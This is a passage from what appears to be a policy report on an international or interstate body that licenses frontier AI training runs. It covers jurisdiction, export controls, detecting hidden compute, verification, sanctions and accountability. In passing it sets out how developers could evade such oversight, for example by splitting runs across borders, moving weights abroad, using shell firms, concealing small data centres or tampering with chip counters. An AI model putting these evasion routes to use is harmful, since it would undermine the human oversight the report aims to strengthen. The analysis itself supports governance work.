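| Share of safe runs refused | 0.5% | +$65 million | 10% | −$220 million |

The chance that a run is dangerous affects the result most, because informed people disagree about it by factors of hundreds or thousands. The system breaks even at about one dangerous run in 1,100. Someone who believes the figure is one in 100 will calculate a benefit 11 times the cost, and someone who believes it is one in 100,000 will calculate a cost 90 times the benefit, so better estimates of delay would not settle their disagreement.

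If a dangerous run might kill most of humanity, the harm *H* could be $1,000 trillion or more, and prior approval would be worth its cost even if only about one run in a million were dangerous. But nobody has evidence precise enough to tell one in a million from one in a hundred million, so a larger estimate of harm doesn't settle whether to require approval. People who use such numbers are choosing how cautious to be without enough evidence, and governments should make that choice openly when they write the law.

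The formula is more useful for deciding how much review each run should get, because *p* varies from run to run. A run that repeats a tested method at a tested size is probably much safer than one that uses ten times as much compute as any before it. If the chance of danger in a routine run is one in 100,000, the expected benefit in the example falls to $2 million, the cost of one day's delay. Such a run should get a quick check, and the body could save its 60-day reviews for runs that go well beyond earlier ones in size or method.

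*d* should include only dangers that the developer would have missed or ignored. If OpenAI would have paused a run anyway, refusing it adds nothing. A refusal also prevents little harm if the developer then trains the same model in another country. Both points reduce the benefit, perhaps by a lot, and an estimate of *d* for a new body with few experts would be low at first.

Delay is the burden on developers that the body can control most directly. Anthropic moved the pre-training of its next advanced model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. If officials reviewed an application while the developer was already doing such work, the review might add only a few days.

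## Reaching training runs across borders and enforcing decisions

Refusing to approve a training run achieves little if the developer can carry out the same run beyond the approval body's reach. That reach depends on grounds of jurisdiction, which are the links between an activity and a territory that entitle a government to regulate the activity. Five such links could apply to a training run: the location of the data centre, the home of the developer, the sale of the model, control over chips and cloud services, and harm felt in the territory.

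Governments have more freedom to make rules about events abroad than to enforce them there. In the *Lotus* case (1927), Turkey had prosecuted a French ship's officer after a collision at sea killed eight Turks. The Permanent Court of International Justice allowed the prosecution, but held that a state may not exercise its power in another state's territory without permission. A European body could therefore declare a training run in Brazil unlawful, but could not send inspectors to switch off the machines without Brazil's permission.

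| Ground | Legal basis | When it works | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the data centre | Power over territory | Before and during the run | The developer can train elsewhere |
| Home of the developer | Power over a country's own companies | Before and during the run | A foreign subsidiary can do the training |
| Sale of the model | Power over the domestic market | Mostly after the run | Models that developers keep in-house |
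| Chips and cloud services | Power over exports and local suppliers | Before the run, if the developer still needs supplies | Chips already delivered |
| Effects in the territory | Serious and foreseeable harm at home | In principle before the run | Proof, and enforcement abroad |

### The data centre and the developer

Location is the strongest ground for jurisdiction, because officials can enter the building, seal the machines or have the electricity cut off without help from abroad. It also covers foreign developers that rent chips in the territory. The founding law should count the whole run toward the threshold if any substantial part of it takes place in a member state. Otherwise a developer could split a run across several countries and keep each country's share below the threshold.

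Governments may also regulate their own companies abroad. The US embargo on Cuba, for example, covers foreign subsidiaries that American companies own or control. An approval body could similarly bar companies based in member states from training a large model anywhere without permission, and fine them at home if they did.

But a subsidiary must also obey the law of the country where it operates. In 1965 the US government told the American company Fruehauf to stop its French subsidiary from supplying trailers bound for China. The subsidiary's French directors sued, and French courts appointed an administrator, who went ahead with the contract. A country that wanted the investment from a training run could protect a local subsidiary in a similar way.

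### Access to the market

The EU AI Act reaches foreign developers mainly through their sales in the EU. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* reproduces the rule, which covers providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union". A Californian developer with French customers falls under the Act even if it has no office or computer in Europe.

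Article 2 goes further for AI systems, the products that companies build from models. It covers foreign providers and deployers if people in the EU use the system's output. This comes close to jurisdiction based on effects, but it does not cover a model that has produced nothing that people in the EU use.

Timing is the main weakness. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, placing on the market means making something available in the EU for the first time, which normally happens after training. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the AI Office was expected to clarify how the duties apply during development, but that the Commission's guidelines explain little of this. A developer can also stay out of Europe. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that when another company builds a model into its product, the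 original developer remains responsible unless it explicitly excluded the EU market.

Members of an approval body could ban the sale of any model trained without permission. A developer that needed customers in member countries would then have a reason to apply before training, but one that kept its model in-house would not.

President Emmanuel Macron of France has proposed a looser condition, that access to markets should depend on agreeing to the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security. He brought governments and AI companies together to sign the call on 9 November 2026. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), developers promised to publish known risks, let independent experts evaluate their models and build in ways to shut them down. Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including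 cross-border harm. Macron made the market access proposal later, in a video message to a UN summit in Barbados. dpa-AFX reports that, by his count, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed.

The proposal would give the Paris Call some force, which it now lacks. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the French presidency's communiqué contains no timetable or sanctions. But the reported commitments do not include asking permission to train, so a company could meet Macron's condition and still start any run it liked. The condition would matter to an approval body only if the governments added prior approval to the principles. They would also have to apply it equally to their own developers, because world trade rules let governments restrict services to protect life or security, but not as a cover for arbitrary discrimination.

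### Chips, cloud services and the June 2026 order

Controls on the supply of chips can work before training starts, because developers cannot train models without chips. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It also claims power over some goods that foreign factories make with American technology.

These export controls have gaps after a chip is sold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that they rely on governments being able to check who uses a chip, detect smuggling through third countries and stop restricted buyers from renting similar chips in the cloud. The controls don't provide any of these abilities. Export control is also a federal power, which would be a problem for a compact of US states, but the compact could still regulate cloud companies that operate in its members' territory.

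In June 2026, the US government used export law to restrict access to finished models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), an order on 12 June required the company to cut off all foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied. It understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but considered the bypass narrow and harmless.

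Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June (Gokkoyun, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, 2026), and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. According to a letter from the Commerce Secretary quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the company had promised in return to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on releases of future models, which gave officials some influence over models beyond the two covered by the order.

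The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) explains that the department sends such letters fairly often about chip exports to China, but had never issued one this broad.

The order's legal basis is doubtful. US rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who gets an answer from a model has not received the technology, because the user never sees the weights or code. The government could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The essay finds this unconvincing because the rules on releases inside the country exclude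 compiled software, even though skilled engineers can reverse-engineer it. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the department withdrew it.

The law is clearer for weights, because handing them over probably does count as releasing technology. This matters for training runs that cross borders, since a developer has to send the weights to move a partly trained model abroad. The Biden administration briefly put weights on the export control list, as Lawfare recounts, but the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025. Restoring it would give the United States a way to stop a developer from starting a run at home and finishing it abroad.

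Supply controls become less effective if a government uses them too bluntly. Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports Macron's warning that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment. According to AP's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026), he also promised more money for France's own AI industry. Countries that build their own supply are harder to influence through these controls.

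### Effects felt at home

Competition law offers the best precedent for controlling conduct abroad based on its effects at home. In 1996 the European Commission blocked a merger of two platinum businesses in South Africa, although the South African authorities had not objected. The EU's Court of First Instance upheld the decision in *Gencor v Commission* (1999), holding that the Commission could act if the merger would foreseeably have an immediate and substantial effect in Europe. The merger rules required approval in advance, so the case shows that a regional authority can refuse permission for a transaction on another continent.

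An AI body would find this test harder to meet. The Commission could predict the effect on platinum prices from market shares, but nobody can say with similar confidence that a particular training run will harm a particular country. The platinum companies also needed to sell in Europe, so they had a reason to obey. A body relying on effects alone could do little more than publish its objection if it had no such leverage and no assets to seize.

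### What US states may do outside their borders

A compact of US states would also face the dormant Commerce Clause. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts infer from this that states may not unduly obstruct such trade even if Congress has passed no law. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025) identifies three limits. A state may not discriminate against outsiders, impose burdens on trade that clearly exceed the local benefits (a test called *Pike* balancing, after a 1970 case), or control conduct that takes place wholly outside its borders.

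The Supreme Court relaxed the third limit in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in cruelly small spaces. Californians buy nearly all their pork from other states, so the law mainly affected farmers elsewhere. The farmers sued and lost, and all nine justices rejected the idea that state laws controlling conduct in other states are almost automatically invalid.

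The justices disagreed about *Pike* balancing. Three thought judges could not sensibly weigh farmers' costs against the moral and health benefits that California claimed, but the other six wanted to keep the test. Four of those six thought the farmers had shown a serious enough burden for their case to continue. A different AI law could therefore still fail the test.

Supporters of state action can argue that a ban on selling unapproved models would work like California's pork law. It would apply equally to local and outside developers, and a company that disliked it could leave the state's market. Protecting residents from cyberattacks is at least as strong a reason for such a law as preventing cruelty to pigs.

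Opponents have a good reply. The Court stressed in *Ross* that a farmer could keep a separate herd for California, but no developer would train a separate frontier model for four states, so the permit rules would in practice govern the model that everyone in the country uses. Perault and Ramaswamy, who wrote for the venture capital firm a16z, add that a developer could be liable in New York because another company used its model there. They also cite a 2025 federal appeals court ruling against a Minnesota drug-price law that had regulated sales between companies outside the state.

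In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer (2025), of the free-market think tank R Street, told Congress that the burdens of state rules on frontier models would outweigh any local benefit. He also argued that states lack the technical expertise and secret intelligence available to federal officials. That is a fair criticism of a single state's office, but a shared agency could hire experts that one state could not afford.

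*Edgar v. MITE* (1982) is probably a closer precedent for a permit system than the pork case. Illinois required anyone making a takeover bid for certain companies to register the bid with the state, which could block it nationwide. The Supreme Court struck the law down because its burden on interstate trade exceeded the local benefits. A compact that barred a Texas company from training in Texas without permission would involve a similar power. A ban on sales within the member states would be safer. Drafters who want the broader power have another reason to seek Congress's consent.

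### A run on three sites

Suppose a developer based in one member of the four-state compact plans the 145-day run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP from the earlier example. Of the 100,000 chips it will use, 40,000 are in its home state, 30,000 in a second member state and 30,000 in a state that has not joined. The developer will sell the model everywhere.

| Part of the case | Ground that reaches it | What escapes |
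|---|---|---|
| 70,000 chips in two member states | Location | Little, if the law counts the whole run |
| 30,000 chips in the outside state | Home of the developer | Training by a separate company |
| Sales in the four member states | Sale | Use before release |
| Sales and in-house use elsewhere | Home of the developer, through permit conditions | Almost everything, if another company owns the model |

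Chip controls would not help here, because no chips or weights leave the United States. If the third site were in another country, the federal government could require an export licence for the chips. If the outside site trained a dangerous model, the compact might also claim authority over it because of the model's effects on compact members, but it would need a court with power over whoever ran the site.

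If the agency refuses permission, the 70,000 chips in the member states must stop, and the outside site alone would need about 482 days to do the work. If the developer found another 70,000 chips outside the compact, it could finish on its original schedule. The agency's power therefore depends largely on how many spare chips are available outside the member states.

Leakage can also occur partway through an approved run. Suppose the agency has approved the first 2 × 10^26 FLOP and then dislikes the test results. The developer could copy the partly trained model to the outside site and complete the remaining 3 × 10^26 FLOP there in about 289 days. A permit should therefore forbid moving weights outside the compact without separate permission. The agency could enforce this against a company based in a member state, and its inspectors could watch the network connections at the two member sites.

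A developer could try to avoid the home ground by creating a company in the outside state. To prevent this, the law could cover any run that people in a member state direct, finance or supply with weights. That would cover a shell company whose engineers still worked in the home state, but not a genuine competitor that had always been outside. Extending the law to that competitor would raise the problem in *Edgar* again.

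The compact would also have to decide which member counts as the host, since a training run needs two of the host state's three votes. If a run were split between two member states and both counted, either delegation could block it. Counting only the state with the most chips would be simpler. The developer could then choose a friendly host by moving some machines, but it would still need eight of the twelve votes overall.

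### Finding undeclared runs

The body can use these powers only if it knows about the run. Koopmanschap and Barten divide control into three parts: preventing violations on monitored chips, making sure new chips enter the system, and finding chips that are already hidden. They consider finding hidden chips the hardest part as thresholds fall, because small sites look like ordinary buildings.

Satellites can usually spot a site with 10,000 H100 chips because it draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips uses the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and a hundred chips fit in a shipping container. In one test, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

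Ten thousand chips are enough for a large training run. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second each, they would reach 10^25 FLOP in 29 days and 10^26 in 289. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that even a site with up to 100,000 chips could escape detection if its owner deliberately conceals it. However, their estimate of what satellites can find rests on a single study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find more.

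A chip register would avoid much of this search by recording each advanced chip from the factory to the data centre and requiring chip owners to report every sale or move. This is feasible because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI processors, and only three companies make the high-speed memory they need. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include a register, but only four include approval before training.

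A new register would not automatically include the chips already in use. Of about 20 million chips that manufacturers had produced, the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to an owner, but had located only 15 percent of the total at particular sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the others, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. These are probably scattered among many owners, but the gap is still a reason to begin a register with a compulsory declaration of existing chips.

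People may be the best source of information, because a large run involves engineers, electricians and suppliers, any of whom may talk. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work for many kinds of violation. According to ABC Color, governments plan to open secure channels for such reports under the Paris Call. An approval body could add rewards and legal protection, including for people who report a site in a country that has not joined.

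### Checking declared runs

A declared run is easier to check because the body knows where to look. Its inspectors could count the chips and compare the total with the developer's records. Suppose the three-site developer declares that it will use 100,000 chips for the run, but the inspectors find 120,000. Over 145 days, the extra 20,000 could perform 10^26 FLOP, enough for a second large run. The developer would have to show what those chips were doing.

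Officials would need detailed records for this. According to the European Commission, developers of general-purpose models in the EU must already keep technical documentation that covers the development process and give it to the AI Office on request. An approval body could also require logs of which chips were used for which task, and could rerun a sample of the declared training to check it. The rerun would need computers that both sides trusted not to leak the code, and Scher and Thiergart say this would be difficult for rival countries.

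*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) rates 20 technical methods by readiness. The table gives its ratings for five of them. The entry for inspections is based on Scher and Thiergart.

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras on site | Usable now | Needs the host's permission |
| Cloud companies' usage and billing records | Usable now | Omits developers' own data centres |
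| Electricity monitoring | Usable now for rough detection | Cannot tell training from other heavy computing |
| Software that recognises training from a machine's activity | Usable now with honest operators | Nobody has systematically tested it against deception |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Needs some more work | Customers can split orders between companies |
| Tamper-resistant operation counters in chips | Needs research | Years from wide use |

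The methods for checking training runs that best suit rivals are also the furthest from ready. Counters built into chips could measure a run without showing inspectors the code, but leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them. Getting enough of the new chips into use would take about four more years, so a body founded in 2027 could not rely on them before the 2030s. H100 chips already count their operations, but engineers designed those counters to find faults, and an owner could probably tamper with them.

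Some hardware measures may be available sooner. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between small groups of chips, for example groups of 128. The chips could still answer users' questions, which requires little data to pass between groups, but they could not efficiently train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could impose this limit with minor changes to existing equipment if inspectors had access to the site. It would suit a data centre that claims only to run models for customers, not to train them.

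For the first few years, therefore, a body would depend mainly on inspectors, records and informers. That should be enough among US states or EU members, where courts can order a company to admit inspectors. Two rival powers would have to accept each other's inspectors in their most valuable data centres or settle for weaker assurance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that verification equipment does not have to be tamper-proof if tampering leaves evidence, as it does with the seals that nuclear inspectors use. This standard is sensible if other members are willing to act on evidence of tampering.

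### Sanctions and who carries them out

Fines are the simplest sanction, but they have to be large. At $2 per chip per hour, the 145-day run costs about $700 million in computing alone. The New York law's maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation would add about 0.14 percent. The FRONTIER Act's fine of $10 million a day for breaking a suspension order would total $1.45 billion over 145 days.

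Even this may be too little. A fine deters a company that thinks only of money if

*q* × *F* > *G*

where *q* is the chance of being caught and fined, *F* is the fine and *G* is what the company gains by breaking the rule. If an unapproved run would bring in $3 billion and the chance of being caught is one in two, the fine must exceed $6 billion. A fine of 3 percent of turnover, as in the EU, would reach that level only for a company with annual sales above $200 billion. An approval body should therefore also be able to take away the gain, for instance by banning use of the model and ordering the developer to delete it. There is a precedent in the US Federal Trade Commission's 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo app. The company had to delete facial recognition models that it had developed with its users' pictures. But officials can rarely be sure that a company has kept no copy of a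 model.

Collecting a fine from a foreign company is difficult if the company has no assets in the territory. France fined the American facial recognition company Clearview AI 20 million euros in 2022 and ordered it to stop collecting data on people in France. In 2023 France added 5.2 million euros because the company had sent no proof of compliance. A body could reduce this problem by requiring applicants to deposit a bond before training, though this would not help against a developer that never applied.

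Stopping the machines is more urgent than punishing anyone, and the data centre operator is the best party to order to do it. The operator has a building and staff in the territory, and it can cut off one customer without closing the whole site. The law could make operators liable for hosting a run above the threshold without seeing a permit, which would give them a reason to check before training began. If an operator refused an order to stop a run, officials could disconnect the electricity, preferably after the developer had saved a copy of its work.

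Who gives these orders depends on the legal form of the body. In the EU, the Commission can fine companies itself, and national authorities enforce its fines under their own court procedures. A compact agency would have to sue. If Congress had consented to the compact, the agency could argue that its claim arose under federal law and ask a federal court for an injunction. The injunction would bind the developer even at the outside site, and a court could punish disobedience as contempt. Without that consent, the agency would have to rely more on state courts, and other states might not help it collect a penalty.

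Federal law could also limit who may stop a model. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Anthropic's draft would leave that decision to a federal judge and expressly bar any other department, agency or officer from suspending development. The draft would also require independent evaluators who found an imminent threat to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. If Congress adopted such a bar on suspensions, any later consent to a compact should expressly exempt the compact's agency.

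An international body would have no police and would depend on its members to enforce its decisions. The country hosting an illegal run should act first, because it controls the site. If it refuses, other members can stop supplying chips, close their markets to the model or freeze the developer's assets. They may hesitate, since sanctions also hurt their own companies. A treaty could make these steps automatic unless a large majority voted against them.

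The EU adopted a voting rule of this kind in 2011 to discipline euro countries with excessive deficits. A fine recommended by the Commission takes effect unless a qualified majority of governments rejects it. When Spain and Portugal missed their targets in 2016, the Commission recommended fines of zero. An AI treaty would have the same weakness if only one cautious institution could start the sanctions process. Inspectors who confirm an illegal run should therefore be able to trigger the first sanctions themselves.

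## Holding the body to account

A body that can stop a training run, fine a developer and trigger sanctions needs someone to check how it uses those powers. When several governments share the body, none of them can do this alone. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg described this problem in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Hess v. Port Authority Trans-Hudson Corporation* (1994). She wrote that voters can direct the policy of their own state, but that the political accountability of an agency created by an interstate compact is "diffuse" because no single state controls it.

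Officials later used the agency in that case, the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, for political retaliation. In September 2013, officials loyal to New Jersey's governor closed access lanes from Fort Lee to the George Washington Bridge because the town's mayor had not backed the governor's re-election. They claimed to be studying traffic. The agency's executive director, a New York appointee, reopened the lanes after four days. In *Kelly v. United States* (2020), the Supreme Court overturned two officials' fraud convictions because, although they had abused their power, they had not tried to obtain money or property. An official who delayed a developer's permit on a technical pretext might escape punishment for the same reason.

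### Governments, applicants and the public

Member governments want the approval body to stay within the powers they gave it. Developers want a fair hearing and a way to correct mistakes. The people a dangerous model could harm want the body to take the risk seriously, but many of them live in countries that have no seat on it. The legal scholar Richard Stewart asks whether the law on global regulators should keep officials faithful to those who gave them power, protect private parties' rights, or secure the interests of national or global publics.

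These interests can conflict. If a developer can sue over a refusal but nobody can sue over an approval, officials will find it safer to approve. If governments can dismiss members at will, they can stop the body from exceeding its powers, but they can also force it to approve a training run they want.

The main theory of how to hold such bodies to account is global administrative law. International regulators increasingly do the work of government agencies, so under this theory they should have similar duties. *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law* (Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart, 2005) argues that this body of law is already emerging, but concedes that it is not yet unified. A 2004 working paper by Kingsbury and colleagues covers both formal organisations such as the World Bank and informal networks of national officials. According to *Global Governance as Administration* (Kingsbury,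 2005), even the Forest Stewardship Council, a private body that sets standards for certifying timber, faces demands for transparency, consultation, participation, reasoned decisions and review.

The MIRI draft treaty clearly falls short of these standards, because its American and Chinese inspectors could refuse a training run without giving a reason.

Carol Harlow, a British scholar of public law, argued in 2006 that the theory's principles are mainly Western and could work against developing countries. An American developer could send a team of lawyers to a hearing on a new threshold, while a poor country might struggle to send one official. The Indian scholar B.S. Chimni objected in 2005 that fair procedure does little good if the underlying rules are unjust, and may make them look legitimate. His objection would still apply to a body that let only two countries decide who may train large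 models, even if it published excellent reasons for its decisions.

These are good arguments against relying on procedure alone. But developers and the public would still be worse off if the body did not have to give reasons for its decisions or submit them to review.

### What the tools cost

| Tool | Whom it helps most | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment and removal of members | Member governments | Members may favour the government that chose them |
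| Published reasons | Applicants and the public | Staff time and the risk of revealing secrets |
| Public comment | The public, if it takes part | Delay |
| Internal appeal | Applicants | A second group of scarce experts |
| Court review | Applicants | Years of uncertainty |
| Audit | Member governments and the public | More people with access to secrets |
| Funding rules | Depends on who pays | Influence for whoever pays |
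| Expiry dates | Member governments | One legislature may be able to end the system |

Governments can keep a lot of control over a body by appointing and removing its members, as they do at the Port Authority. Each state chooses six of its twelve commissioners and can remove them for cause, and each governor can veto the actions of that state's commissioners. A similar veto over training permits would encourage developers to lobby governors directly. Fixed terms, with removal only for misconduct, would give members more freedom to refuse a training run that their own state wanted.

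Published reasons help a developer correct its application and let everyone else see whether the body treats similar training runs alike. They also give opponents more to attack in court, so officials may write long, defensive decisions. A standard form with a page on each main finding would limit this.

*Public comment* suits general rules better than individual permits. A comment period as long as Lake Tahoe's would take up all 60 days suggested earlier for reviewing an unusual run. Companies are also likely to dominate the process. In a 2006 study of 40 US federal rules, Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee found that agencies tended to change their proposals in the direction business commenters wanted. An AI body could pay an independent advocate to comment on behalf of the public.

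An audit could compare the forecasts that the body accepted before each run with what the finished model could do. If the body repeatedly underestimated what models could do, the auditors would have evidence that it approved runs too easily. Wrongful refusals would be harder to detect, because a run that never took place produces no model to test.

*Expiry dates* force legislators to reconsider a power, but they rarely end it. The US Congress created Section 702, a major foreign surveillance power, with an expiry date in 2008, then renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. But if a whole compact had an expiry date, every member's legislature would have to renew it, and a single refusal could destroy the agency. It would be safer for only particular powers to expire, such as the power to lower the threshold, while existing permits and suspensions stayed in force.

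### How the European Central Bank answers for its decisions

The European Central Bank (ECB) is the most useful working example of a licensing authority shared by many countries. Since November 2014, a new bank in the euro area has needed its authorisation. The national supervisor examines the application and can reject it. If the supervisor supports it, the ECB makes the final decision. The ECB can also withdraw a licence. Its supervisory powers come from a specific article of the EU treaties, so it is less exposed than an ordinary EU agency to the limits on delegating powers.

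A bank that objects to an ECB decision has one month to ask the Administrative Board of Review to examine it. The board has five members, all from outside the ECB and the national supervisors. They check whether the ECB followed the rules on procedure and substance, but must respect its discretion. They have two months to give an opinion, which does not bind the ECB. The ECB must then adopt a new decision, which can repeat, change or cancel the original. The original stays in force until then unless the ECB suspends it.

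The whole review can take more than three months. A bank that expects to operate for years can tolerate that delay, but the example training run would take only 145 days. An AI body might therefore allow ten days to appeal and twenty for an opinion.

The bank can also go to the EU's General Court, with or without an internal review, and from there to the Court of Justice on points of law. Six French banks asked the ECB to let them leave certain savings deposits out of a calculation of how much capital they needed, because French law required them to pass the money to a state-owned institution. The ECB refused, and in 2018 the General Court annulled the refusals, partly because the ECB had not examined the deposits closely enough.

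But in 2023 the Court of Justice overturned a later judgment in favour of another French bank, Crédit Lyonnais, because the General Court had replaced the ECB's assessment of risk with its own. Courts reviewing training permits should probably follow the same rule. Judges can tell whether officials ignored a test result, but they are poorly placed to decide for themselves whether a model is likely to escape.

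Court review can also be too slow to help. The ECB withdrew the licence of the Latvian bank Trasta Komercbanka in March 2016, and the General Court rejected the bank's challenge only in November 2022. Meanwhile, a liquidator tried to end the case by dismissing the bank's lawyer. The Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that the lawyer could continue, because the Latvian supervisor had proposed the liquidator, creating a conflict of interest.

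The European Parliament must approve the head of the ECB's supervisory board. The head attends public hearings, answers written questions, and holds confidential talks with a few senior members of the responsible committee. Parliament cannot reverse a decision about a particular bank, and only the ECB can propose removing the head. These limits protect individual licences from political pressure, but they leave Parliament with little to do after a bad decision except complain publicly.

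The ECB's arrangements serve banks better than the public. Only people or organizations that a decision is addressed to, or that it directly and individually concerns, can use the Board of Review, so ordinary depositors normally cannot. EU environmental law gives the public more access. Under rules that the EU extended in 2021, environmental groups can ask an EU institution to reconsider an act that may break environmental law. So can 4,000 members of the public if they come from at least five member states, with at least 250 from each. A similar rule would let people challenge an approval to train a model. The body could exclude groups funded by competing developers, to prevent developers from using the rule to delay their rivals.

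### Whether anyone can sue

All of this assumes that the body can be sued. In the United States, the Eleventh Amendment shields a state from most suits in federal court unless it consents. Landowners at Lake Tahoe tested whether a compact agency shares this protection. They sued the Tahoe agency in 1973, claiming that its land-use rules had destroyed the value of their property.

In *Lake Country Estates v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the agency was not immune from suit. The counties funded it, counties and cities chose six of its ten members at the time, and its obligations did not bind either state. California had also sued, unsuccessfully, to make the agency follow the state's wishes. The landowners suing the agency could also rely on the main federal civil rights statute, which covers people who act under state law, even though Congress had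 consented to the compact. One reason was that the only federal member had no vote. An AI agency with a voting federal member might therefore fall outside that statute.

The agency's members received more protection than the agency itself, because they are immune from federal damages claims over legislative acts such as adopting an ordinance. Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented on this point because the public had elected none of the ten members, so voters could not correct their abuses. In an AI agency, a vote to change the compute threshold would clearly be legislative, but a vote on one developer's permit looks more like an executive act, so members might have less protection.

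*Hess* concerned two workers injured on a railway that the Port Authority owned. They sued too late under the states' one-year limit but within the three years that federal law allowed, so immunity would have ended their cases. The Court let the cases continue by five votes to four, mainly because the Port Authority funded itself from tolls, fees and other income, and the states did not pay its debts. The Court distinguished Washington's transit system, which a lower court had found immune because governments covered its deficits.

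Drafters therefore face a trade-off, because an agency funded by states depends less on developers but is more likely to be immune from suit. *Supreme Court rules that New Jersey Transit can be sued* (Howe) reports a unanimous March 2026 decision that let two injured men sue New Jersey's transit agency in other states. The governor could appoint and remove the agency's board and veto its actions, but the agency was a separate corporation, formally liable for its own judgments. A compact could likewise combine close political control with a legal form that lets people sue.

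International organisations are harder to sue. In 2008 the International Finance Corporation (IFC), part of the World Bank Group, lent $450 million for a coal-fired power plant in Gujarat, India. An internal audit later criticised the IFC's supervision of the project. Local farmers, fishermen and a village sued the IFC in Washington in 2015 over pollution from the plant. The IFC argued that it had the almost complete immunity that foreign governments enjoyed in 1945, when Congress passed the law giving international organisations immunity.

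In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court held that such organisations have only the immunity that foreign governments have today, which does not cover certain commercial activities. Justice Stephen Breyer dissented, warning that this would expose development banks to lawsuits over their central work. The farmers still lost, because the D.C. Circuit (2021) found that the "gravamen", or core, of their complaint was in India. SCOTUSblog's *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2022) records that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case again. After seven years, no court had decided whether the IFC had wronged the farmers.

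An international AI body would probably be even safer from US lawsuits, because granting or refusing permission to train is a governmental act, not a commercial one. The IFC also argued that lawsuits would let one member's courts second-guess the members' collective decisions. That concern would be serious if courts in a developer's home country could overturn a refusal that every other member supported. The Court replied that an organisation's charter can always set a different level of immunity. The founding text of an approval body should therefore specify how much immunity the body has.

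| Question | Suggested rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which court can review decisions? | A named federal court for a US compact; for a treaty body, a tribunal with judges from several countries | No member's courts should control the others |
| Who can go to court? | Applicants, member governments and qualifying public groups | Approvals need review as well as refusals |
| Does a decision stay in force during the case? | A refusal does; a court can suspend an approval | A finished run cannot be undone |
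| Does the body pay damages? | Only for bad faith or a leak of secrets | Large claims could frighten it into approving |
| Are members personally liable? | Only for deliberate misconduct | Qualified people would otherwise decline to serve |

The rule on damages should treat approvals and refusals alike. If developers could claim hundreds of millions of dollars for a wrongful refusal, while victims of a wrongful approval could claim nothing, the body would have a financial reason to approve. Approval should also not excuse the developer from liability for harm its model causes.

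### Secret evidence

An application would contain code, training methods and security plans that rivals and thieves want, so the body could not publish all of it. It could issue a short public decision at once and release most of the rest later. In the *Baumeister* case (2018), which concerned documents held by Germany's financial regulator, the EU's Court of Justice presumed that business secrets lose their sensitivity after five years unless the company shows otherwise. AI methods become outdated faster, so two years might be enough, but information that could help someone build a weapon should stay secret.

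Military and intelligence secrets create a different difficulty because they may have to be kept from the applicant itself. For example, if an intelligence service warns that foreign spies have entered a developer's data centre, and the body refuses permission without explaining why, the developer cannot show that the warning is wrong.

The case of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, shows how courts can respond. In 2001 a UN committee listed him as a supporter of terrorism, and the EU froze his assets. The EU's Court of Justice ruled for him in 2008 because he had been given no chance to answer the evidence, and again in 2013 because the EU had not substantiated the allegations. In 2013 the court also held that an authority may withhold evidence from the person concerned for security reasons, but if it withholds the evidence from the court too, the judges must decide without it. The Security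 Council created an ombudsperson to review such listings in 2009, and the UN removed Kadi's name in 2012.

An approval body could follow the same rule and give the developer at least a summary. British immigration courts also use a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who sees the secret material and argues for the excluded party, but who usually may not discuss it with that party. With either method, intelligence services may share less because judges or outside lawyers will read what they provide. Both methods would work much better in a compact of US states than in a body that included both the United States and China. Neither country would show the other its best intelligence, so members might have to vote on evidence that only one of them had seen.

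### Dependence on the industry

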